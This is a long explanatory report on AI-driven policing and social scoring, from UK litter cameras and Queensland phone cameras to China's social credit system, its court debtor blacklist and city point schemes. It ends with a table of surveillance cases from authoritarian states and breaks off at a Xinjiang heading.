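# Social credit scoring, AI policing and the long-run risk of enforced conformity

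## What the concern is and how automated enforcement works

AI policing is the use of artificial intelligence to detect rule-breaking, identify people, judge their conduct or trigger a penalty. In social scoring, an authority combines records of many kinds of behaviour into a number or grade and treats people better or worse because of it. Police forces and local councils on several continents already run parts of such systems, often for everyday purposes like catching drivers who hold a phone at the wheel. The concern is that these tools could make people conform to the rules and values of whoever holds power, and keep those values in place for a very long time.

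*AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay on Schneier on Security, predicts that cameras and databases will soon detect a person who shoplifts, litters or jaywalks, add the offence to an official record and issue a fine immediately. Its larger concern is chilling effects, in which people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear being watched or punished. Its main example is the acceptance of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, both of which were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Public opinion changed first and the law followed, a process that needed a counterculture that lived by the new morality before it was legal.

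This is a forecast with little measurement behind it, and it is easier to test in pieces. The full argument has five links:

1. AI makes monitoring cheap, so an authority can watch more people for more kinds of conduct.
2. The authority ties what it observes to sanctions or scores.
3. People conform, because they expect to be caught.
4. Conformity hides dissent or removes it.
5. The enforced values therefore persist.

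Each link depends on the ones before it, so someone who gave every link an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about one chance in three. Researchers can measure what monitoring costs, who gets punished and how people react. Sometimes they use a natural experiment, which estimates cause and effect from an event or an accident of geography instead of assignment by the researcher. But nobody can observe a century of persistence in advance, so that part has to rest on argument.

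### One piece of litter, step by step

An enforcement system has to detect an act, identify the person, link the act to other records, judge whether it broke a rule, apply a sanction and hear any appeal. For example, a human warden sees someone's wrapper fall in the street, asks for a name and address, perhaps checks for earlier penalties, decides whether the person dropped it or the wind took it, and writes out a penalty that the person can pay or contest in court.

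Newcastle City Council's *Fixed penalty notices* reports that the council issued 3,126 litter penalties in 2016/17, or eight or nine a day. Recipients paid 86 per cent of them, and 99.7 per cent ended in payment or a conviction, so the main limit on enforcement was how few litterers the council caught. This is a long way from full enforcement, in which the authorities detect and sanction nearly every breach of a rule.

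Councils have started to use AI for sensing. In Carlisle, in northern England, Cumberland Council is testing a camera that reads number plates and records waste thrown from vehicles (Eichler, 2026, *Cumberland Council trials AI cameras to catch litterbugs in Carlisle*). Drivers who are caught must pay £150, and the same camera can detect dog fouling and dumped rubbish. Brent Council's *AI Cameras Catch Offenders Within Hours* (2026) describes cameras in London that switch on when they detect suspicious movement and send the pictures to an enforcement team. Rediff's *BMC installs AI-powered camera to curb garbage dumping in Mumbai* (2026) reports on a pilot camera at one of the city's 286 known dumping spots, which speaks a warning to people who dump garbage. These cameras are placed at hotspots, and some still need a person to monitor the footage, as trained operatives do for West Northamptonshire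 Council's AI camera tower.

Next, the enforcer has to link the footage to a name. For vehicles, number plates have long made this possible. In the LitterCam pilot in Maidstone, described in RAC's *Litterbug drivers caught on camera to be hit with £120 fines*, software read the plate, the national licensing agency supplied the registered motorist's details, and the council posted the penalty. Because a plate identifies the car but not who threw the litter, regulations from 2018 let English councils outside London penalise the registered keeper, even if someone else threw it. Buckinghamshire Council's *First civil enforcement penalties issued for littering from vehicles in Buckinghamshire* reports three such penalties of £500 each. In one case, the vehicle's owner received the footage, and the fine came out of the driver's wages.

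Pedestrians have no number plates, so automated enforcement against them depends on face recognition. Hong Kong's police turned on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists crowd monitoring, plate reading and the tracking of criminal suspects among the network's AI uses. It does not list littering, but identifying someone who litters would involve the same technical step of matching a face to a name.

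A trivial offence can become more serious when it is linked to other records. A warden might look up earlier litter fines, but an AI system could link the wrapper to purchases, journeys and friendships. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the general point in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), while refusing to let the US department use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. He noted that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can combine records that look harmless into a picture of a person's whole life. DW describes a Chinese police system that draws on mobile payments, ticket purchases and social networks, so that officers can anticipate a foreign reporter's route without sending cars to follow. In *From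 Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They count the reuse of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment among the features that enable authoritarian practices, in democracies as well as autocracies.

There are good figures on the judging step for other small offences. The Australian state of Queensland uses AI cameras to spot drivers who hold a phone or wear no seatbelt. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the AI made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million to human reviewers at the company that runs the cameras. The reviewers sent 137,000 to the state revenue office, where two officials check each case. The office issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew.

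Roughly one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine, which suggests a low base rate (the share of a population that has the trait a system is looking for). When the base rate is low, even a good filter flags many people who are not targets (false positives) for each one who is. Company reviewers dropped about 95 per cent of what the AI passed to them. Had Queensland fined everyone the AI flagged, it would have issued some 24 times as many fines. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because the auditors explain that the state has people check many cases while the AI's accuracy improves. A system without reviewers would presumably use a stricter threshold, which would miss more offenders (false negatives).

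A sanction is easy to automate when it is a letter. Physical force is harder to automate, but companies are selling that too. At a police technology fair in the Chinese city of Lianyungang, Tay (2026), in *How to catch a baddie*, saw a robot dog that fires a restraining net at a person who raises a knife. Its makers have trained it to respond on its own to more than 200 scenarios. A product at a trade fair is weak evidence of what police can do. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reported that it was hard to tell how many of the systems on show at another Chinese industry conference worked.

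A Queensland driver can contest the fine in court, and Zhao (2026) reports in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* that, according to Hong Kong's police, officers still review whatever the AI flags. But Sania and colleagues found that human oversight can exist on paper and fail in use, because the people operating a system do not comply with it. An authority that issued many more fines without adding judges would also weaken the right to appeal, even if the law stayed the same, because the courts could not keep up. Appeals normally settle whether the person broke the rule and seldom consider whether the rule is a good one, which is the question that matters most for the long-run concern.

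### What language and vision models add

Officials can now ask about camera footage in ordinary words by using language models, which are AI systems that can read and write text, together with vision models, which connect text with images. Cameras that recognise faces and licence plates are an older technology, as are large databases.

Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times report, says users can now type descriptions such as two men handing over a bag, a person who changes clothes several times in a day, or a car that keeps passing the same spot. A European official told the newspaper that his country could now "look for behaviour, not objects". Israeli intelligence used such methods on hacked traffic cameras in Tehran, along with human sources, to locate the meeting at which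 Iran's supreme leader was killed in February 2026. The report also says that Israel used great resources to search for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, including software that recognises a person's walk, but soldiers came across him by chance.

*China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a Financial Times report based on procurement documents and interviews, gives the fullest account of this technology in domestic policing. With China's older cameras, officers could search footage automatically only by supplying a matching image. The newest products from Hikvision, the country's largest maker of surveillance equipment, accept a prompt such as "a woman wearing a red hat". They also send alerts about crowds forming, erratic driving or someone lingering by a bridge, which police treat as a sign of suicide risk. In 2024 the public security minister told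 police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting trouble. *海康，被AI改写* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that visitors to a Shanghai trade show in July could ask a Hikvision camera what kind of scene it was viewing and whether there was any safety risk, and read its answer on a screen.

Olcott's figures suggest that adding AI to China's camera networks is now cheap. One town in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras and the analysis software, or about 5,100 yuan per camera. Across 12 tenders, budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment, in the mid-2010s, at 300 billion yuan. The upgrade is cheap largely because that equipment is already in place, and some forces keep their cameras and replace only the servers behind them. Money is still a constraint. AI cameras can cost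 up to three times as much as older models, and some local governments have been late in paying for the equipment they already have. The extent of the upgrade is also uncertain. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* retells Olcott's story with "millions" of cameras, a number that isn't in the original. The evidence that the upgrade saves police time comes from people in the industry.

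Monitoring text may matter more than monitoring video for detecting dissent. Computers have long let governments collect lists of who contacts whom, but finding out what people said took human analysts. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, what is new is that this reading can be automated. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie gives an American example of how much material goes unread. The US Treasury's financial crime unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. Anyone who appears in those files has had a kind of privacy that depended on there being too few people to read them.

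Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects the separate functions to merge, with AI gathering information, planning, commanding units and patrolling. He describes the present Chinese system as corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and says this is why the party wants to replace so much of it. He doubts that the replacement will give the party the control it wants, because a vast population remains inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' blunders cause hardship.

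### Fines, blacklists and scores

The penalty that follows detection affects how far the pressure spreads. A fine applies to one act and normally ends with payment. A blacklist is a public or shared official list of people or firms that have broken a rule, and those on it lose access to certain services until they are removed. An essay on Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job, could not repay his loans and was blacklisted. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised his face at a crossing, and a billboard displayed his name and identity number and labelled him untrustworthy.

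A score goes further because it can combine unrelated kinds of conduct. If a litter fine, a late bill and an angry post all change the same number, a cautious person has reason to avoid things that no law forbids. Some scores are much narrower. *Garbage Trucks Now Have AI Cameras To Score Your House* (Collins, 2026) describes an American company that gives homes a "blight score" based on street-level pictures. That score grades a building's upkeep, and it would become part of a social score only if someone combined it with the owner's other behaviour and treated the owner accordingly.

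China's social credit system is a loose collection of credit records, blacklists and local schemes meant to reward trustworthy conduct and punish untrustworthy conduct. Sania and colleagues describe it in passing as a system for "behavioral scoring", which fits only part of it.

### Obedience, belief and lasting values

Three drivers might each have a different reason for not throwing a wrapper out of the window. The first sees a camera ahead and is obeying the law. The second expects the passengers to disapprove and is conforming to a norm. The third thinks littering is wrong and would take the wrapper home even on an empty road. A camera would record the same thing in all three cases, but the drivers would behave differently from one another if the camera broke or the passengers got out. Studies that count offences therefore provide little evidence of whether enforcement has changed anyone's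 mind.

With political opinions, the gap can become active pretence. Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view or loyalty that one does not privately hold, as when an employee applauds a policy at a meeting and criticises it at home. This is why the argument above includes the phrase "hides dissent or removes it". Hidden dissent may return as soon as the pressure lifts, but there may be much less to return if children grow up without ever meeting the dissenting view.

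Lock-in is a point after which some important feature of society is very unlikely to change for a very long time. A law can last two centuries without lock-in if people had a fair chance of repealing it at any stage. Widespread obedience today therefore does not by itself amount to lock-in. The argument that obedience would become permanent needs further premises, chiefly that automated police would obey orders that human officers sometimes refuse.

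Whether persistence would be bad depends on what persists. The worry is about distorted elite values. A value held by those who direct enforcement is distorted if it fails either of two standards. It fails the standard of informed reflection if its holders would give it up once they were well informed, as with rulers who ban a harmless medicine because they believe it is poison. It fails the standard of free discussion if the governed would reject it in open debate.

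The two tests can give different results. Rulers who understand their society perfectly and care only about staying in power may pass the test of informed reflection, since no further facts would change their minds, but fail the test of free discussion. If the public shares its rulers' mistake about the medicine, it might endorse the ban after an open debate, and the ban would then fail only the test of informed reflection. Both tests depend on what people would think under conditions that may not exist. The test of free discussion is especially hard to apply where enforcement is strong, because people who falsify their preferences in public may well do the same to pollsters.

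## China's social credit systems in policy documents and fieldwork

Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant, founded the Mercantile Agency in 1841 to tell wholesalers which distant shopkeepers were likely to pay their debts. His correspondents, many of them small-town lawyers, reported on a shopkeeper's drinking, marriage and honesty as well as his property, and clerks copied the reports into ledgers for subscribers. A bad report could ruin a business, but only because lenders and suppliers chose not to deal with it.

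The Chinese state has kept personnel files since the Mao era. A person's file, or *dang'an*, starts at school and follows them from job to job. It contains grades, appraisals, disciplinary decisions and political judgements, and the person normally may not read it. Social credit deals with trustworthiness, as a credit bureau does, but officials do much of the recording, as they do for personnel files. It also adds publicity, since a blacklist depends on ticket offices, lenders and sometimes neighbours knowing who is on it.

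### From counterfeit toys to a national plan

American credit bureaus directly influenced the Chinese system. In 1999 Huang Wenyun, a Shenzhen entrepreneur who was losing sales of educational toys to counterfeiters, toured eight US cities and wrote to the premier, Zhu Rongji, to recommend a credit management system. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, Zhu approved and Huang put 300,000 yuan of her own money into a research group, where the sociologist Lin Junyue worked from 17 American credit laws. China's leaders were worried about public morals as well as bad debts, and in 2002 President Jiang Zemin announced that China would build a social credit system.

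The name "social credit" misleads English speakers. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, planners replaced "national" with "social" in 2002 to signal that society would build the system, and the word had little to do with how people treat one another. The planners were worried about fake products, companies that ignored regulations, and "triangular debts", in which A lends to B, B to C and C to A, and nobody can pay until somebody else does. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, traces the system back further, to the 1990s, when officials wanted ratings for rural borrowers who had no financial history.

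Little happened for years, apart from the central bank opening a national credit register in 2006. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a planning outline for the years to 2020. It set broad aims and let ministries and local governments choose the data and methods, which is how China often tries out a policy. By 2019 the central government was tracking about 650 city schemes, and 46 central agencies were involved, up from 15 in 2007. None of the plans defined social credit, and when researchers asked local officials in 2019 what it was, they were asked in return, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?"

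### Limits since 2019, and a law that has not arrived

Chinese legal scholars led the opposition, arguing that credit should concern debts and compliance with the law, not eating on the subway. In July 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body that leads the work, told cities to use personal points for rewards, not penalties. Some cities kept deducting points. During the pandemic, Weihai, in Shandong province, deducted points from office workers who were not wearing masks, and Shanghai set up a blacklist for breaches of Covid rules and recorded 96 breaches in less than a month.

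In December 2020 the State Council restricted blacklisting to serious violations, required every penalty to have a basis in law, and said that local governments that ignored these tighter limits would lose their pilot schemes. The commission's deputy director, Lian Weiliang, admitted that some local schemes had imposed penalties without proper legal grounds. Over the next few years, most of the local experiments closed or fell out of use.

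A draft law of November 2022 was supposed to give what remained of the system a legal basis. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, called it a "Franken-law" because it combined loan repayment, regulatory compliance and good behaviour, which are poor guides to one another. China does not appear to have enacted it. NPC Observer's page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026, and CMS, an international law firm, had no further news of it in April. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) does not include it among the bills it describes from the legislature's August session. The system still runs on party and government documents, court rules and clauses in other laws.

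The authorities have kept building the system on that basis. In March 2025 the party and government issued 23 measures for a system covering every type of entity. A summary from China's State Council lists inconsistent rules and poor data sharing among the remaining problems, eleven years after the outline. The full text, General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), begins with the state's own conduct. A department that breaks its commitments to investors or contractors gets a mark on its record and loses access to some funding and awards. In November 2026 the commission and the central bank added a national list of rewards for trustworthy conduct, according to People's Daily Online's *国家“守信清单”让诚信的价值被看见* (2026).

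"Credit repair", the procedure for clearing a bad record, has followed new national rules since 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* sets them out for companies:

- A serious record, such as a revoked licence, stays public for one to three years.
- A general record, such as a large fine, stays public for three months to a year.
- A minor record, such as a warning, stays public for up to three months and may never appear at all.

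After the minimum period, a company that has put things right can apply through the Credit China website and should hear back within 10 working days, or 20 in a complex case. The record comes down automatically at the end of the maximum period. A company that lies in its application gets a new public record lasting three years. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) summarises the plan behind these rules, which also promises appeals and help with the forms at counters in government service halls.

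Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary in the official press, says that credit repair never deletes historical facts and only changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired". CMS instead describes repair as removal, after which the credit platforms may no longer use or share the record. Both accounts can be true if authorities stop publishing a repaired record but keep it on file.

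On 2 April 2026, the day after the repair rules took effect, the State Council's general office released a plan for a single comprehensive rating of companies. Companies now get separate ratings from the tax, customs and environmental authorities, and CMS expects a unified score later. The national score China is building is therefore for companies, not individuals. Local versions of such a score have differed little between companies. In Zhejiang province, 90 per cent of 531 listed companies received a good or excellent score, and six received a poor one.

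### Four systems under one name

The Stanford SCCEI research brief *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* divides social credit into blacklists for serious violations, the central bank's financial credit records, commercial scores from technology companies, and city schemes that reward and punish everyday behaviour. Only the city schemes are social scores in the full sense, and 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have one. Many of the schemes that Beijing was tracking in 2019 never became full social scores. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, found that only half of the 62 pilot projects she studied could track both individuals and companies by 2022.

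Like credit bureau records elsewhere, the central bank's records cover borrowing and repayment, and lenders consult them. A blog at the University of Cologne describes them as one of the most mature parts of the system, with stricter and clearer data protection rules than the parts in which state bodies collect the data. The bank has also used the records to help the economy. Under the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), it agreed to hide overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each, dating from 2020 to 2025, for anyone who repaid in full by the end of March 2026, without requiring borrowers to apply.

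Sesame Credit, a commercial score, probably accounts for much of the alarm abroad about Chinese social credit. Ant Financial, a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015 for customers who had no credit card or loan history. It turned their shopping habits into a three-digit number. One executive suggested that people who bought beer might count as less trustworthy than those who bought nappies. Five per cent of the score came from the scores of a user's friends, which gave users a small incentive to have friends with high scores.

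In 2017 the central bank refused a licence to Alibaba's Sesame Credit, objecting that Alibaba would be scoring customers while also lending to them, handling their payments and selling them goods. Koetse describes in *Baihang and the Eight Personal Credit Programmes* how the bank then took a stake in a new company, Baihang, whose partners include Alibaba, Tencent and six other firms. The bank uses Baihang to press technology companies to pool their data for credit reports. Sesame Credit still exists, but it is voluntary and has little practical use.

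### The court list of judgment defaulters

China's most powerful blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which introduced it in 2013, a few months before the planning outline. It names judgment defaulters, people and firms that have not obeyed a court order, usually to pay a debt. If a debtor loses a case and does not pay, the creditor can ask a court to enforce the judgment. If the court concludes that the debtor could pay but is refusing to, it can add the debtor's name to the public list without needing cameras or predictions of anyone's behaviour.

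People on the courts' debtor blacklist may not fly, take high-speed trains, buy property or send their children to private schools. Courts have blacklisted some companies over an unpaid fine of just 500 yuan (about $70) and banned their executives from flying or leaving the country. The South China Morning Post's *Life as one of China’s 13 million ‘deadbeats’ means slow trains* describes a debtor named Kong who lived on as little as 500 yuan a month outside Beijing. He said he could repay his debts only if a new business succeeded, but that customers and partners avoided him because he was on the list. His creditors replied that he had tried everything to avoid paying.

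Published totals differ because some count everyone ever put on the list and others count only those still on it. Courts listed nearly 13 million people between 2013 and the end of 2018, but many have since been removed. The China Story gives a more recent figure of about nine million, which is fewer than one in a hundred Chinese adults. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026) reports that the number on the list fell for the first time in 2024 and fell another 5.2 per cent in 2025. If the total was nine million at the end of 2024, about 8.5 million people were still on the list at the end of 2025.

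Xi (2026) reports in *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* that courts made 2.34 million listings in 2025 and 2.67 million removals through credit repair, which accounts for about 330,000 of this decline. A fall of 5.2 per cent from nine million would be about 470,000, so either some names came off by other routes or the nine million was a little high. The decline has continued. According to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026), new listings in the first nine months of 2026 were about 1 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, even though the courts received 10 per cent more enforcement cases.

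A debtor can leave the list by paying, and courts now try to keep some people off it. They are supposed to distinguish debtors who refuse to pay from those who can't. A debtor with no assets should not be listed, and one who is willing and may be able to pay can get a grace period. In one case the court cites, judges in Anhui province helped a food supplier reach a settlement and keep trading, and the supplier repaid 9 million yuan on time. Debtors who defy judgments can still go to prison, and courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to carry them out. One debtor was prosecuted after getting a temporary exemption from the spending ban by pretending to need medical treatment and then going abroad to gamble.

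The court also claims that 18.85 million debtors have paid over the years under pressure from the list. Many probably did, given the hardship of being on it. But courts can also seize money and property, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many would have paid without the list.

### The debtor on the billboard

The essay on Schneier on Security presents Lao Duan, the debtor on the Beijing billboard, as a case of automated shaming. Vanek Smith and Garcia (2018) interviewed him for American public radio in *What It's Like To Be On The Blacklist*, and their account does not mention face-recognising cameras or a visit to Beijing.

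Lao Duan traded coal in Shanxi province with borrowed money. When a change in government energy policy ruined the coal market, he could not repay about $1.5 million, and a court put him on the debtor blacklist. He found out when he could not book a high-speed train to Beijing online. Later, while driving through the centre of town, he saw his name, identity number and identity-card photograph on a large roadside screen that scrolled through local debtors. He began stopping at the screen to see whether his face would appear again.

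Without the cameras, this is an old-fashioned public notice on an electronic board. A 2016 Reuters report in Business Standard describes such notices in Shanghai, where a court displayed 76 debtors on screens outside five shopping malls and received no tips from the public. The following year, according to Fortune (2017), the court, the party's publicity department and the banking regulator called on local authorities to set up platforms for exposing defaulters. The practice continues. *集中曝光132人！江西多地法院发布失信被执行人名单* (2026), a notice on behalf of courts in Jiangxi province, publishes 132 names and invites readers to look for people they know and urge them to repay.

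Vanek Smith and Garcia also show how other people add to an official penalty. Lao Duan said that people resented seeing a debtor enjoy himself, and that he could relax only with other blacklisted coal traders, whom he had started inviting to dinner. He had repaid about $300,000 by then. Chinese lawyers told the reporters that leaving the list was technically possible but never seemed to happen, even after full repayment. That is no longer true, as there were 2.67 million removals in 2025. A trader who was trying to repay his debts, as Lao Duan was, might also get a grace period today.

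### City points, from Rongcheng to Meritown

The picture of a government that deducts points for bad manners comes largely from Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong. In 2014 the city began scoring each of its 738,000 residents, eventually on 391 indicators. Under its 2019 standards, residents lost five points for jaywalking, ten for an extravagant wedding, and fifty for spreading negative information on the messaging service WeChat. They gained points for giving blood. Residents with good grades received preferential treatment in public services, and those with bad grades could lose their subsidies.

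The scheme affected villagers more than city people. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes village notice boards with red stars beside residents' names, where six stars added up to a flag. Seven years after the system started, few people on the street in the urban centre, a 15-minute drive away, had heard of it or knew they had a score.

Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, told The Wire China that Rongcheng's scheme "horrified" Chinese policymakers and legal scholars because much of what it punished was not illegal. When the national limits came in, the city made the scheme voluntary, dropped the penalties for low scores and shortened the list of behaviours it scored. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

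The best evidence on how a scheme of this kind worked comes from *Trusting by Numbers*, a 2024 article by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, which Stanford SCCEI summarises. They studied a city of a million people, which they call Meritown to protect its identity. The city is officially a national model, and its system tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed its 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, and compared the rules with two databases of Chinese law. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and carried out more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. This fieldwork makes the study much stronger than a reading of the rules alone, but it covers only one unusually ambitious city.

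Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. The system has 389 rules, including 124 that reward residents and 265 that punish them. Residents with the top grade get perks such as discounted heating, and those with a D face police monitoring. Residents can appeal online.

An imaginary schoolteacher who lived through the pandemic there might have had this record, using point values from the study:

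| Event | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 1,000 |
| Volunteers for ten hours | +2 | 1,002 |
| Goes out without a mask | −10 | 992 |
| Earns extra money as a private tutor | −20 | 972 |
| Joins the city's disease control work | +100 | 1,072 |
| Abuses a family member | −50 | 1,022 |

The teacher finishes 22 points above the starting score, despite having abused a relative. A court would consider the intent and circumstances of each act, whereas the score converts every act to points on a single scale. Liu and Rona-Tas give a starker case: 300 hours of volunteering earn 50 points, exactly enough to cancel the deduction for the abuse. But 71 severe offences lower the grade directly, whatever the resident's point total. A conviction for drunk driving drops even an AAA resident to B.

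Other laws or regulations already punished 66 per cent of the offences for which Meritown deducted points, and 83 per cent of the severe ones. But if the first figure applies to all 265 penalty rules, about 90 of them covered conduct that no other law or regulation punished. The city could also change its rules much faster than a legislature can change a law. It added rewards for volunteering when it ran a campaign for civic engagement, and a penalty for not wearing a mask when Covid arrived.

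The penalties for petitioning bear most directly on enforced conformity. A petition is a complaint that a citizen takes to government offices instead of the courts, which is legal in China but often discouraged by local officials. Political offences are the largest group among the 71 severe offences, at 25 per cent, and two-thirds of them, about a dozen rules, involve petitioning the local government. A resident with a grievance against an official could lose a grade for complaining. Appealing against the lost grade would not help much, because the rule would stand. The people who wrote these rules had an obvious interest in them, and it is hard to imagine the residents choosing them in an open debate.

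The system also treated groups unequally. Rural residents faced 28 per cent of the penalties and had 6 per cent of the opportunities for reward, while urban residents faced 12 per cent of the penalties and had 48 per cent of the opportunities. These shares presumably count only rules aimed at particular groups, because two-thirds of the penalty rules applied to everyone. Government employees had more ways to earn points but were watched more closely, and officials used the score to discipline them as well as the population. Employees lost points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they needed bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. Since 2020, only volunteering has counted towards these bonus points.

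Some of these penalties may have been dropped since, because Meritown's regulation predates the national limits of December 2020 and Liu and Rona-Tas finished their fieldwork in 2022. But the city added the mask penalty after the commission's 2019 order, which suggests that orders from Beijing took some time to have an effect, even in a national model city.

### Clerks, volunteers and very little AI

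People did nearly all of this work. In Rongcheng, local officials and volunteers went round with clipboards. In Meritown, the traffic police and banks sent in their records, and staff of the village and residential committees reported everyday matters such as how people disposed of their trash. Littering would have affected a Meritown resident's score because someone on a committee saw it and wrote it down, whereas a British council now looks for litter with a camera.

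Combining the records was harder than collecting them. Chen Lei, an official in charge of data in Shandong, complained that he had to take a list of what he needed from department to department, and that many kept their data on paper and would have had to type it in by hand. Liu told The Wire China that most local systems failed because they could not build a central pool of data. *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation from Leiden, also finds a gap between the party's vision of technology as a tool of government and what officials managed to implement.

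The part of China's social credit systems closest to computer prediction is a risk index for companies, which the market regulator has been building from government data and what people write about companies online. It estimates how likely a company is to break a rule and how much damage that would do. A high score brings more inspections but no punishment, so the regulator has avoided some of the legal objections to blacklists. The experiments were fairly crude. Some used social media comments that a competitor could have planted, and others treated a firm as riskier if its legal representative was young.

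Part of the job would be much easier for a city that tried to build a system like Meritown's today. Language models can read scanned forms and match records that departments keep in different formats, and cameras can monitor the rubbish bins. But departments that guard their data would still have to agree to share it, and officials would have to decide what social credit is for, which they have not done in more than twenty years.

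### A mythical score and a real precedent

Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, said in 2018 that China's social credit system aimed at "controlling virtually every facet of human life". News reports often made the same mistake by treating separate schemes as one. The presenter who introduced Lao Duan's story told listeners that "China's scores" take account of what people buy and how they treat their neighbours. At the time, Sesame Credit scored shopping and a handful of cities scored neighbourliness, and neither score was connected to the court list that Lao Duan was on.

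Daum, writing for the European University Institute (EUI), points out that neither the 2014 outline nor any other high-level document on social credit mentions a social credit score. On his reading, the system mostly gathers records that government bodies had already created, such as licences and penalties, and publishes them for a limited time. He doesn't deny that the Chinese state watches its citizens closely, but the police do that under their own sweeping powers, with tools like the searchable cameras Olcott describes, and don't need a credit score for it.

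Other scholars accept most of these corrections but still find the system alarming. In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu set out to correct myths in the foreign press, then describe four mechanisms that do exist: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people, and joint sanctions, in which many agencies punish a person for an offence against one of them. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, argue that the result is a state that can monitor and evaluate its subjects comprehensively and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. They also criticise the system for judging individuals out of context, as Meritown's scoring does. Yongxi Chen has also objected that the system punishes people on the basis of a fictional quality, trustworthiness, rather than their legal liability. He adds that the party can turn such a vague notion to new purposes whenever it likes,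 and the Covid blacklists support this point.

The critics of the myth are right that China has no national personal score, so the score cannot be cited as a working example of AI control. "Comprehensively" also overstates what was possible given the data-sharing failures. But the concern about enforced conformity arises when an authority ties unrelated parts of life to obedience, even without a national score. The court list does this to millions of people when it keeps a debtor's children out of a private school. Meritown went further by penalising a lawful way of complaining. Both precedents show that officials will build such links even when they have to use paper and volunteers.

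Joint sanctions are still official policy. New blacklist rules from China's financial regulator took effect on 1 October 2026. An economist quoted in Ni (2026), *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*, says the core of the rules is the old slogan "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere". The rules are narrower than the early local schemes and cover conduct such as obtaining loans by fraud or licences by bribery. The regulator must give notice and hear a defence before listing anyone, and those on the list can apply for early removal after a year.

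China's record offers less support for the idea that such systems become permanent. Within about eight years, Rongcheng's scheme went from a showcase to an embarrassment and then became voluntary. Legal scholars and even state media openly criticised such schemes. The city of Hangzhou proposed a health score that would have deducted points for smoking and drinking, but public anger forced it to withdraw the proposal after four days. However, the central government decided how far to retreat, and it gave way on practices that were harming its own project, so we can infer little from this about what it would do if critics attacked something it cared about more.

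The economist Ni quotes hopes that the new rules will in time move businesses from "not daring" to be dishonest to "not wanting" to be. Fieldwork has found little sign of such a change in attitudes, as distinct from behaviour. Rongcheng may be the closest test, because it removed the penalties. People then lost interest in their points, but nobody seems to have checked whether they also started jaywalking again.

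## Case reports of AI used to enforce conformity in authoritarian states

Residents of Rongcheng lost points for ignoring the city's rules. Authorities in Iran, Moscow and the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Henan have used software to help decide whom to fine, confine or detain. The role of artificial intelligence varied considerably across these four cases.

| Case | Rule enforced | Data | Part played by software | Sanction | Observed result |
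|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, from 2016 | Loyalty to the party, limits on Muslim customs | Phones, checkpoints, cameras, electricity meters, home visits | Recognises faces and vehicles; flags people, mostly by simple rules | Questioning, camps, prison | Mass detention, religious practice driven out of sight |
| Iran, from 2022 | Compulsory hijab | Cameras, photographs, reports from the public | May match faces to identity cards; extent uncertain | Summonses, fines, impounded cars | Continued defiance |
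| Moscow, from 2021 | Limits on protest and anti-war speech | Metro and street cameras, police photographs | Finds known faces in crowds | Detention, fines, prosecution | Mass protest almost vanished, for several reasons |
| Chinese health codes, 2020–22 | Pandemic limits on movement | Travel, test results, contacts | Assigns a colour; officials overrode it in Henan | Quarantine, no travel | Depositors in Henan protested anyway |

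### Xinjiang's policing platform

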